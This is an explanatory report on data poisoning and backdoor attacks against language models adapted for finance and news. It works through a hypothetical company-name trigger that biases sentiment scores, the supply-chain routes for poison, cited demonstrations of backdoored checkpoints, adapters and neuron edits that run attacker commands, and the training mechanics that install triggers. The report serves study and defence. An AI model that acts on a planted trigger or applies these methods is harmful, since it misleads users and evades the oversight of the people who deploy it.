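# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on language models fine-tuned for economic and news content

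## Background: specialised language models and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The output that the attacker wants the model to produce in response is called the target output. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so its owner may have no reason to suspect anything.

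Financial firms and news organisations adapt general language models by training them further on text from finance, economics or news. The resulting domain models are also open to backdoor attacks. People use these models to judge whether a headline is good or bad for a company, summarise articles and answer questions, and a backdoor tied to a company's name could bias any of those outputs. Most of the research concerns general models and everyday text such as film reviews, so applying its results to financial and news models requires some care.

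### How a domain model is made

Training begins with pretraining. The model reads a very large general collection of text and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

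Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and x_t is the token at position t. The sum is small when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct prediction is always the next token.

Continued pretraining usually keeps this objective and changes the text. A Japanese project, *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026), selected high-quality financial text from public sources such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and trained two open models on it, Qwen3-14B-Base and gpt-oss-20b. *Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that pretraining a financial model typically takes more than 100 billion tokens, and that Baichuan4-Finance used 500 billion. Datasets of this size are too large for any staff to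 read in full. Academic groups often skip this stage because they cannot afford it.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a task. Each example pairs an input with the desired output, such as a headline with the label "negative" or an article with its summary. According to *Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models*, several well-known financial models used between 30,000 and 150,000 such examples, though one used more than 1.5 million. People no longer write most of them by hand. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) introduces three sets of 44,652, 4,475 and 329,828 examples. The largest set, which makes up about 87% of the total, is synthetic.

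Fine-tuning need not change every weight. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adapts a model to a task and that people can share separately. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then A is d by r and B is r by k, with r far smaller than d or k. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and r = 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the original. The adapter file is therefore small, and anyone who loads it into a model adds whatever behaviour those numbers encode.

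Developers usually begin from a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that others can download and build on. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) points out that a model adapted to a domain inherits behaviours from its checkpoint, including many that nobody measures. The paper discusses useful behaviours, such as following an unfamiliar instruction, but a backdoor could be inherited in the same way. Not everything carries over, though. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* found that training on a narrow dataset can damage financial skills the starting model already had.

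### What these models do, and who uses them

Sentiment scoring is the oldest of the three tasks covered here. The model reads a headline and returns "positive", "neutral" or "negative", or a number, which a trading system can use directly. According to *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026), FinBERT, a small model of this kind, was made by fine-tuning Google's BERT on Financial PhraseBank, a public collection of labelled financial sentences. BloombergGPT, which has 50 billion weights, followed in 2023 and was trained from scratch on a large financial corpus. Sentiment was central to BloombergGPT too. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) counts two of BloombergGPT's five public financial tests and five of its twelve internal ones as sentiment tasks. FinGPT was built more cheaply, by fine-tuning open models.

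All three models are now mostly out of use, although researchers still use the two smaller ones for comparison. In *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026), FinGPT labelled 92% of 4,846 Financial PhraseBank sentences correctly and FinBERT 89%, compared with about 80% for the general models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. FinBERT was trained on the same collection, so some of its lead may come from familiarity with the data. *Not All News Is Equal* (2026), a paper on forecasting aluminium prices from news, cites work in which fine-tuned DeepSeek, Qwen and LLaMA models consistently beat FinBERT.

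Firms still fine-tune in 2026 where they think their own judgment is worth teaching. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from June, describes how the hedge fund Bridgewater trained the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to sort financial documents for its investors. Across six tasks the model averaged 84.7% accuracy, against 78.2% for the best general model tested, and cost 13.8 times less per task to run. (The comparison included GPT-5.4; stronger general models have appeared since.)

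According to the same account, Bridgewater first bought labels from outside vendors and found that many were wrong. It trained a model on those labels, ran the model over the same examples, and sent its experts only the examples where the model's prediction differed from the label. This is a sensible way to catch honest mistakes, but if a model has learned a consistent set of labels planted by an attacker, its predictions will tend to match them, and matching labels are not sent to the experts.

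Summarising and rewriting are more typical of newsrooms. Fortune (2024) reported that the BBC was fine-tuning an open-source model on its own data. BBC R&D's *Accuracy, trust, and style* (2025) lists rewriting, headlines, tagging and summaries among the tasks of its fine-tuned model, and says the model can also check other AI systems' output for editorial compliance. A backdoor in a model used for such checks could affect text that other systems wrote.

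For the third job, answering questions and writing commentary, many organisations connect general models to their own data. Bloomberg made its ASKB assistant generally available on 15 October 2026 (Bloomberg, *De volgende evolutie van ASKB*, 2026). The assistant draws on several commercial and open-weight models, according to Fi-Desk's *Bloomberg Terminal gains conversational AI interface*. Lucy (2026), in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*, reported that OpenAI's tool for investment bankers connects outside financial data to GPT-6 Astra, a general model. The Japanese economic newspaper Nikkei combines the two approaches, using its own model to find articles and an outside one to summarise them, according to Reuters Institute's *What Nikkei learnt from building its own Japanese AI chatbot*. The most automated of these examples is Redazione Zero, an Italian news site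 that Kahn (2026) profiled in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*. Agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models gather the news, and the system selects, writes and checks the stories, adds a daily editorial, and publishes the stories without human approval.

Poisoned fine-tuning data is therefore a direct concern for Bridgewater and the BBC, which train models on examples they have collected. An organisation that only connects a general model to its archive is less exposed to this risk, but it still depends on whoever trained the model and on the text given to the model.

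### A backdoor, formally

In a hypothetical example, an investment firm fine-tunes an open model on 50,000 labelled headlines to score company news. An attacker has planted 250 of these headlines to make a company called Corvell Steel look good. Each planted headline names Corvell and is labelled "positive".

Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on input x with weights θ. Let θ_c be the weights the firm would have obtained from clean data and θ_p the weights it gets from the poisoned set. The attacker wants two things at once:

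$$f(x; \theta_p) \approx f(x; \theta_c) \quad \text{for ordinary inputs } x$$

$$f(x^*; \theta_p) = y_b \quad \text{for triggered inputs } x^*$$

where y_b is the target output, in this case "positive". A headline about another steelmaker's recall of faulty girders should still come out negative. The same headline with Corvell's name in it should come out positive.

The firm's own training installs the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues write the poisoned objective as the usual loss on clean examples plus the same loss on planted ones, with the attacker's label in place of the true one. Both terms use the same loss, so the training software fits the 250 planted headlines just as it fits the clean examples.

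In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives the planted examples false labels, such as "positive" for bad news. In clean-label poisoning, every planted example is labelled correctly so that it passes inspection. The attacker supplies headlines about Corvell that really are favourable and relies on the model to associate the name with the "positive" label. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, note that clean-label attacks generally need a higher share of poisoned data.

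Triggers also vary. Early attacks used strings such as "cf", which rarely occur in ordinary text. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, sort triggers by level, from single characters and words up to sentence structure, meaning and style, and consider the last three stealthier. Someone has to insert a rare string into the input, but a semantic trigger is defined by what the input is about, and ordinary users set it off without knowing. Corvell's name is a semantic trigger, so an analyst who has never heard of the attack activates the backdoor by scoring the day's news about the company. The attacker does not need to touch the model or its inputs again.

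### Three measures

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define it as an average over n triggered test inputs:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(y_i, f(x_i^*; \theta_p))$$

The success function F compares the correct answer y_i with the model's answer. For a sentiment label, it is 1 if the model gives the target label and 0 otherwise. For a summary, which has no single right answer, it can take any value between 0 and 1, such as a score for how favourable the text is.

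A fair test uses only headlines whose true label differs from the target, because a decent model would label good news positive even without an attack. If the firm collects 200 neutral or bad headlines about Corvell and the model marks 180 of them positive, the attack success rate is 90%. That figure needs to be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model. Raghuram and colleagues fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, a small general model, on film reviews and measured a success rate of 99.23% with poisoning and 9.87% without it, the latter due to ordinary error alone.

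Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right. An attacker wants the poisoned model to match a clean model on this measure. A firm that does not suspect an attack will compute one overall accuracy figure on a mixed test set, which is a poor way to detect a backdoor. If the set holds 5,000 headlines and ten of them concern Corvell, getting all ten wrong lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

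The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of training examples. For the Corvell model it is 250 / 50,000, or 0.5%. Published rates do not always use this denominator. In one of Raghuram and colleagues' main experiments, "5%" means 181 examples as a share of the positive reviews only, so the share of the whole training set was smaller. The rate alone does not determine whether an attack will work, because success may depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share.

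### What a backdoor is not

Prompt injection could also make a model speak well of Corvell. It places instructions in the text a model reads in use and does not alter the model's training. For example, somebody might hide an instruction in a Corvell press release for AI systems to rate the company highly. Removing that instruction removes the effect. A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so it can work even when the text contains no hidden instructions.

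A simpler case is a misleading input, such as a false statement from Corvell about record profits. If the model scores the statement positive, it has classified the text correctly, and the fault lies with the company. Raghuram and colleagues also treat test-time evasion separately. In that attack, the attacker searches for a small change in wording that makes an untampered model give a wrong answer.

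Unintended bias is the hardest thing to distinguish from a backdoor, since both are stored in the model's weights. A model may favour a company because its training text was favourable to it. Models also differ without any tampering. *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* cites an argument that different language models give systematically different sentiment scores to the same text. An entity-swap test runs the same text through a model with only the company or person's name changed, and compares the outputs. If the model scores a girder recall as bad news for every steelmaker except Corvell, it has learned something about that name. The test cannot show whether anyone intended this, so an investigator would also need the training data or some record of where the weights came from.

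### Two kinds of attacker

The attacker in the Corvell example controls only some of the data. He might work for a labelling vendor, or write headlines that end up in the collection. He does not choose the base model, the training settings or the other 49,750 examples, and he cannot check the trained model before the firm uses it. He may have even less control than this. Raghuram and colleagues describe crowdsourcing arrangements in which a worker supplies only the answer to a given text, so only dirty-label poisoning is possible, and others in which a worker can add instructions but cannot alter the answers.

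The other kind of attacker builds the whole model. For example, someone might train a steel-sector sentiment model, plant a backdoor in it and offer the checkpoint or adapter for free download. This attacker can use any amount of poisoned data, rewrite the training objective, edit weights directly, and keep testing until the backdoor works and accuracy on clean inputs looks right. Fendley and colleagues call this "model poisoning" and reserve "data poisoning" for the first case.

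Results for an attacker who controls training do not necessarily apply to one who can only supply or label data. A method that requires control of the training objective is little evidence of what a dishonest labeller could do. Research on data poisoning does not always separate the two cases clearly. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers assume the attacker knows how the victim will train the model, which an outsider would often have to guess.

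The difference also affects what a defender can inspect. A firm that trained on poisoned headlines still has all 50,000 of them and can search for the planted ones, whereas one that downloaded a finished checkpoint may have only the weights.

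## How poisoned material reaches a specialised model

An attacker can get poisoned material into a financial or news model through four main routes: the web pages and news text that developers scrape, the datasets they download, the people they pay to label examples, and the checkpoints and adapters they build on. The routes differ in what the attacker must control and who could notice the attack. Most of the recent demonstrations involve coding assistants, but financial and news models take in data and files in the same ways.

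### Web pages and news text

Anyone who can publish a web page can put text where a scraper might collect it, but having the right text in place when the scraper arrives is harder. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two cheap ways to do this.

One way to poison training data is to buy expired domain names. The publishers of several large image collections released only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloaded the images separately. Some of the domains on those lists had since lapsed. Anyone who bought one could replace the harmless content the curators had seen there with new content, which everybody who later downloaded the collection would receive. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images.

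Poisoned material can also reach a model through Wikipedia. Developers usually train on a periodic copy of the encyclopaedia, which keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. Volunteers may undo a malicious edit within minutes, but their correction does not reach a copy already made. The copying software works through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a particular article and change the article just beforehand. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way if nobody took other defensive measures.

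Buying expired domains works only partly for poisoning news text, because an archive such as Common Crawl stores the text of each page, and a new owner can change only later crawls. The old address of a defunct trade magazine might still be worth buying, since a developer who selects sources by reputation could have it on an approved list. The Wikipedia attack, which times a malicious edit to be copied before it is reverted, carries over more closely. If a news site publishes a false story and withdraws it an hour later, a dataset that copied the story within that hour will keep it. An attacker with more money could issue press releases or run a network of false news sites.

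Both of the 2023 attacks have simple remedies. A dataset's publisher can attach a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, to each web address, so that altered content fails the check. Wikipedia can leave very recent edits out of its copies or copy the articles in random order. Hashes are less convenient for news, because editors often change pages for innocent reasons and the check would reject those pages too.

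The amount of text an attacker needs is a larger obstacle. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) pretrained general Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned text, then trained them on only clean data to be command-line assistants. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model ran the attacker's command on about 92% of triggered inputs, so the clean training had not removed the backdoor. Some attacks still worked at a rate of 0.0005%.

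A financial model pretrained on 100 billion tokens would reach the 0.1% rate with 100 million poisoned tokens, or about 100,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. The lower rate corresponds to about 500 articles, which one person with a language model could produce quickly. But a success rate just above zero is of little use to someone who wants to slant a company's news reliably. Zhang's models also learned to run a command, which is a different task from slanting a summary.

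An attacker who only publishes pages for others to scrape controls the text but not the labels. This does not matter in continued pretraining, which uses no labels. In fine-tuning for sentiment, however, someone else decides whether each headline is positive. The attacker is therefore mostly limited to clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoned examples are correctly labelled, unless they can write headlines that the labeller gets wrong.

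Inside the firm, the people who choose sources and set filters are the most likely to notice poisoned material, but they look at lists of sites and summary statistics far more than at articles. Outsiders may be better at spotting it. A Wikipedia editor sees the malicious edit, and one of Corvell's competitors might well notice a sudden run of flattering coverage.

### Shared datasets

An attacker who publishes a dataset chooses both the text and the labels, so they can use dirty-label poisoning. They might assemble 50,000 useful financial headlines, mislabel 250 of them and release the whole set for free. Language models can now write and label most of the headlines at low cost. The attacker could also contribute poisoned examples to an open collection that someone else maintains, which avoids the need to build a reputation.

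*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft published on 12 November, covers the post-training supply chain, the outside materials that developers use after pretraining. It treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as two parts of the same problem. Either can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine. A financial firm that downloads labelled headlines takes the same risk with its data, though the harm would more likely be a false rating than a stolen password.

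This route is in one respect the riskiest for the attacker, because the poisoned examples stay public, next to the name of the account that uploaded them, and anyone who downloads the dataset can search it. A researcher who compares its labels with another dataset's might notice that bad news about Corvell is labelled "positive" unusually often. However, few users of a free dataset have a reason to look that closely, and those who paraphrase it or merge it into a larger one make its origin harder to trace.

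### Paid annotators

Annotators are the only attackers discussed here whom the victim pays. A dishonest annotator needs an account with a labelling vendor and some patience, but controlling enough of the right examples is difficult, particularly with a semantic trigger.

If 50 workers split the firm's 50,000 headlines equally, and one headline in 500 concerns Corvell, the set contains about 100 Corvell headlines and each worker sees about two. A single dishonest worker can do almost nothing with two headlines. Even a supervisor at the vendor who could relabel all 100 would fall short of the 250 in the Corvell example. To reach 250, an attacker would have to add text as well as label it. An annotator would do better to target a company that appears in the news every day, or a broad topic such as interest rates.

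There is little direct evidence on poisoning by annotators. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, cite an earlier project, PoisonBench, which showed that preference data can carry a backdoor. Preference data record which of two answers a person liked better, and developers use them to adjust a model's style and judgment. A worker who always preferred the answer that was kinder to Corvell would be hard to accuse of poisoning the data, because such choices are partly a matter of taste.

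The faulty labels that Bridgewater bought show that errors can get past a vendor, though nothing suggests that anyone planted them. A firm can guard against a lone attacker by giving each headline to three people and taking the majority label, so that the attacker would need to control two of the three accounts. This triples the labelling bill. Managers can also compare each worker's labels with those of colleagues, company by company, but comparing only overall error rates would probably miss someone who deliberately mislabels one headline in 500.

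### Checkpoints and adapters made by others

An attacker who offers a finished model controls every part of its training, and recent demonstrations suggest that poisoning one costs very little. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in July 2026 for less than $100. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, reports that it took her about an hour. She first taught the model a new coding style, which it kept using even when directly told to return to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a security flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in response to new requests and in subject areas outside the training examples. Larger models were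 easier to alter than small ones.

Antipov describes a model that regularly produced flawed code without needing a particular trigger. Other demonstrations used one. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on a model with 7 billion weights that behaved normally until its input contained one phrase, then stole the user's credentials. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by Mada, describes a backdoor triggered by the software project the user was working on. Mada used a LoRA adapter to put it into five open-weight models of different designs. A project is a semantic trigger, much like a company's name in a news model.

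An adapter can add a backdoor to a base model that has passed every check. In *LoRA backdoor threat*, Hepburn (2026) describes a pharmaceutical researcher whose assistant runs on a clean, well-regarded open-weight model until a 35-megabyte adapter makes it leak data. Hepburn writes for Red Hat, which sells software meant to prevent such attacks, but a bank could still examine the base model thoroughly and learn nothing about the small adapter it loads afterwards.

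Training may not be necessary. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues describe a method from Microsoft that rewrites fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in the network. They find dormant neurons, which contribute almost nothing to ordinary outputs, and change their weights so that each pushes the model towards one chosen token when the trigger is present. The neurons fire in sequence to produce a command token by token. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, seven neurons out of more than 12,000 were enough. After a short refinement of the edited weights on 23 examples, the model issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and never in the harmless ones. Qwen3.6-27B was more resistant, with a success rate of 51% after 23 examples and 83.7% after 2,393.

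The method needs about one neuron per token of output, and the trigger can be any ordinary string in the text, such as "Corvell". Zeng and colleagues tested coding agents, but a sentiment model may output a single token, such as "positive", so one or a few neurons might be enough to corrupt its score. A slanted summary would be much harder to produce this way because its wording has to change with each article.

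Attackers can also tamper with the chat template, a file that comes with many models and arranges the user's words into the form the model expects. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes tests of tampered templates on 18 open models. According to NHI Mgmt Group's *Chat template backdoors expose a new AI supply chain risk*, hidden instructions in the template cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% and made models insert the attacker's web links more than 90% of the time. Because the weights stay the same, this attack is closer to prompt injection than to a learned backdoor, and a firm that checks only the weights would miss it. In October 2026 Pillar Security disclosed BadEngram, a backdoor in open-weight language models, according to The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026), which is based on the company's announcement.

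The $50 and $100 figures cover only making a bad model. The attacker still has to persuade somebody to use it, which takes a plausible account, a useful product and perhaps some luck. Strangers' models do sometimes become popular. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered them to stop them refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. An abliterated model's weights differ from the original's by design, so comparing the two will show changes whether or not there is a backdoor.

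Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably detect a backdoored checkpoint, and says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen its neuron-editing technique in use either. If Semgrep is right about detection, the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. But Zeng and colleagues could detect most of their own edits, so Semgrep's claim is probably too strong.

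flyingpenguin's reply, *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, treats the problem as one of integrity and argues that users need a verified record of a model's origin, reproducible training, and a way to detect changes to the file. Semgrep also asks for records of origin, so the two agree on much of the remedy. Such records would expose a file altered after release, but they would help less if the developer had poisoned the model, unless outsiders could also examine the training data.

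### How a good score carries a bad model into use

Developers adopt datasets and models largely because they improve benchmark scores, a benchmark being a standard test that lets people compare models. Wu and colleagues designed a family of attacks around this habit, which they call BenchDoor. Their attacker has to install a backdoor and also give the developer a reason to use the poisoned data. Wu and colleagues count the second requirement as met if the benchmark score rises:

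$$S_B(\theta_p) > S_B(\theta_0)$$

where S_B is the score on benchmark B, θ_0 stands for the developer's starting weights and θ_p for the weights after fine-tuning on the attacker's data. The two requirements are compatible because most of the data is good. With a poison rate of 5%, the other 95% of the examples still teach the task.

In the simplest version, the attacker supplies poisoned training data and leaves the benchmark alone. In another, the attacker controls both and plants a shortcut that the model learns in training and that improves its test score. The remaining three involve a poisoned test set and a developer who breaks the usual rule against training on test questions. The developer may train on the questions directly, train on new examples that a language model writes from them, or generate such examples and delete those that most resemble the test before training.

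Wu and colleagues tried all five versions on three tasks with two small general models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations. Poison rates of 2% to 10% gave attack success rates between 82.33% and 100%. Rewriting the test questions and removing close copies did little to stop the attack, which still succeeded at least 90.33% of the time. Those steps are meant to stop developers from inflating their scores, not to find poison.

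One of the tasks closely resembles the Corvell attack. The models labelled tweets as positive, neutral or negative. The trigger was semantic (any text about AI), and the target output was "negative". A developer of financial models could encounter the same kind of attack in a free dataset that raised their model's score on Financial PhraseBank but mislabelled news about one industry. Keeping the benchmark's questions secret would not protect the developer, because the simplest version of the attack does not involve those questions.

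In the sentiment and multiple-choice tasks, however, Wu and colleagues measured the gain against a fairly weak baseline, the same model before any extra training. A clean dataset of similar size might have raised the score further, and a developer who had one would have less reason to choose the poisoned set.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) make that comparison in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*. They imagine a security team that uses a model to sort alerts and switches to a fine-tuned version because it scores better. They built 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 harmless and 150 malicious, and added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, which they labelled harmless. The table gives their results for two general models.

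| Model | Training | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Alice's malicious alerts called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | none | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

A team that compared the poisoned model only with the untuned one would see accuracy rise more than fourfold and would probably adopt the poisoned model. Comparing it with a cleanly trained version would give the team reason for suspicion, at least with Llama, where the accuracy of the two versions differs by 13 points. With Qwen, the difference is only about three points.

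The results are less convincing as evidence of a backdoor tied to Alice. About 85% of the ordinary alerts were harmless, so a model that labelled every alert harmless would score about 85%. Qwen scored 17.3% before tuning and 82.7% after poisoning. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as expected if the untuned model labelled every alert malicious and the poisoned one labelled every alert harmless. Karlsen and Eilertsen give no separate result for malicious alerts from other users. An entity-swap test, which runs the same alerts under a different name, would show whether the model had learned to treat Alice's alerts differently or had stopped labelling any alert malicious. In either case, a team that chose the model with the higher score would have chosen the worse one.

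### Are specialised models more exposed?

There are several reasons to think that a financial or news model is easier to poison than a large general one, some stronger than others.

The most common argument that specialised models are easier to poison is that their training sets are small, so a fixed number of planted examples makes up a larger share of the data. For instance, 250 examples are 5.6% of a set of 4,475 but less than 0.1% of a set of 329,828. Financial fine-tuning sets of both sizes exist. The share may not matter much, though. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite work by Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean data. If so, an attacker has to plant about as many examples in a small set as in a large one.

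A small set is also easier to inspect. At ten headlines a minute, one person could read 4,475 in a working day, whereas 329,828 would take about 550 hours. Small size therefore hurts mainly defenders who do not inspect their data. The attacker may benefit instead from the fact that most companies are rarely in the news. If the firm's data contains 100 honest headlines about Corvell, 250 planted ones outnumber them, and this could happen in a large set too.

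Financial and news models also draw on few sources. FinBERT's developers trained it on Financial PhraseBank, and researchers still test models on that collection, so an error planted there could affect both training and evaluation. The range of open sources may also be shrinking. The Datatech Times has reported that seven in ten Canadian news sites block AI crawlers. A developer without licences must rely more on the remaining sites, which may be less careful about what they publish. But having few sources is a weakness mainly when nobody has checked them, since a firm can vet five suppliers much more thoroughly than five million web pages.

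News goes out of date, and each time a model is retrained on fresh text, an attacker has another chance to poison it. The Wikipedia attack worked because the copying followed a predictable schedule, and a model retrained on the first of each month with the previous month's news would have the same weakness. Fewer organisations need to retrain for fresh news than one might expect. Bloomberg's assistant and Nikkei's chatbot look up recent articles when a user asks a question, which moves the risk from the training data to the articles they retrieve.

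An organisation that adapts an existing model, unlike a company that trains a general model from scratch, inherits someone else's weights and usually cannot examine the data behind them. Bridgewater, the BBC and the Japanese financial project all began this way. How much this matters depends on the source. A checkpoint downloaded directly from a large developer has many users who might notice something odd, while a steel-sector sentiment adapter from an unknown account may have a few dozen.

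Limited testing adds to the danger, since a firm that checks only overall accuracy will approve a model that is wrong about one company. But a specialised model should be easier to test properly than a general assistant, which answers questions on any subject. A sentiment model has three possible outputs and a firm follows a limited list of companies, so the firm can run the same few hundred headlines under every company's name. With 200 headlines and 500 companies, that is 100,000 short queries, a modest workload for a small model.

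Firms that use licensed archives and expert labels close some of these routes. A licensed archive excludes expired domains and anonymous websites, and expert labelling makes it hard for an outside worker to mislabel anything. But archives from reputable publishers still contain press releases and articles based on them, so a company can get favourable, accurately labelled text about itself into the collection. Expert review also helps less if the experts see only the labels that differ from a model's, as at Bridgewater.

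Neither measure affects the starting checkpoint. A model that a bank fine-tunes from a major developer's model, using a licensed archive and in-house experts, is probably harder to poison through its data than a general model trained on the open web. A small fund or newsroom that downloads a ready-made sentiment model because of its benchmark score has none of these protections.

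## How a model learns a hidden trigger

Sentiment scoring is the easiest case for seeing how ordinary training installs a backdoor, because the output is a single label and a very simple classifier shows most of what happens.

### Why wrong labels work fastest

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, start from a classifier that only counts words and phrases. Phrase number i occurs x_i times in a text and has a weight w_i. The text's score is the sum of the products:

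$$w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{|V|} x_{|V|}$$

Here |V| is the number of phrases the classifier knows. A high score means good news and a low score means bad news. The classifier converts the score into a probability that the text is positive:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

For an example with the label "positive", the loss L is −log p, which is small when the classifier already considers the text positive. Let x_T be the number of times the trigger phrase occurs and w_T its weight. The gradient, or slope, of the loss with respect to that weight is

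$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1 + e^{w \cdot x}}$$

Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a positive example that contains the trigger, the loss falls as the trigger's weight rises, so training raises that weight. The steeper the slope of the loss, the more the example raises the weight.

For example, two headlines might each name Corvell once, so x_T = 1 for both. The first reports a recall, and the classifier gives it a score of −3, which means about a 5% chance of being positive. If an attacker has labelled it "positive", training on it raises Corvell's weight in proportion to 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 0.953. The second reports record profits and has the same label but a score of +3, so the figure is 1 / (1 + e³), or 0.047. The mislabelled headline raises the weight about 20 times as much.

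The difference comes from the size of the error. Each positive example pushes the classifier by an amount equal to the probability it gave to the wrong answer. That push is close to zero for a headline the classifier already gets right, because words such as "record profits" are enough to predict the label without Corvell's name.

The mislabelled headline also raises the weight of "recall" and of every other word in it. But the training set contains many correctly labelled headlines about recalls, all marked "negative", and training on these lowers the weight of "recall" again. Few correctly labelled headlines mention Corvell, so raising the name's weight fits the mislabelled headline with the least added error on the others.

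The push shrinks as the name's weight grows. If only that weight changes, a rise of 3 brings the recall headline's score to 0 and the push to 0.5. A rise of 6 brings the score to +3 and the push to 0.047, and the name alone then outweighs a fairly bad piece of news.

Clean-label poisoning has much less effect per example than mislabelling, since the attacker can use only headlines that really are favourable. The attacker can recover some of the effect by choosing texts carefully. A text that names the trigger three times has three times the effect, and a favourable text that the model misreads as unfavourable has almost as much effect as a mislabelled one. Wan and colleagues searched existing datasets for examples with both properties, and often found lukewarm reviews that were only slightly positive. The search also turned up many mislabelled examples, which the researchers had to remove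 by hand to keep the attack clean-label.

### From one phrase to other tasks

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, showed that a small number of poisoned examples can make a phrase trigger the wrong label. They fine-tuned RoBERTa Base, a small general model, on 67,439 examples from a collection of film reviews. They added 50 negative sentences that contained a trigger phrase and were labelled "positive", a poison rate of about 0.07%. The model then labelled all 100 negative test sentences containing that phrase as positive. All three phrases they tried, including "this talentless actor", gave the same result. Accuracy on ordinary sentences never fell by more than 0.1 percentage points from its original 94.8%.

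They also made an attack whose planted examples never mention the trigger. Fifty of these still made the model classify 49% of the negative sentences about the film "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. This attack would not work on the word-counting classifier, because x_T would be 0 in the planted examples and so the push would be 0 too. But a neural network processes different words with the same weights, so training on one text changes how it processes others.

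Wallace and colleagues exploited this by estimating what a single training step on a candidate example would do:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the weights before the step, θ′ is the weights after it, and η is the step size. The researchers replaced the candidate's words one at a time, looking for replacements that made the model with weights θ′ more likely to classify negative sentences about the film as positive. They did not need the victim's own weights, since examples made using their own models also worked on newly trained ones. The resulting sentences read like nonsense and would probably make a person who saw one suspicious, but searching the training data for the film's title would not find them.

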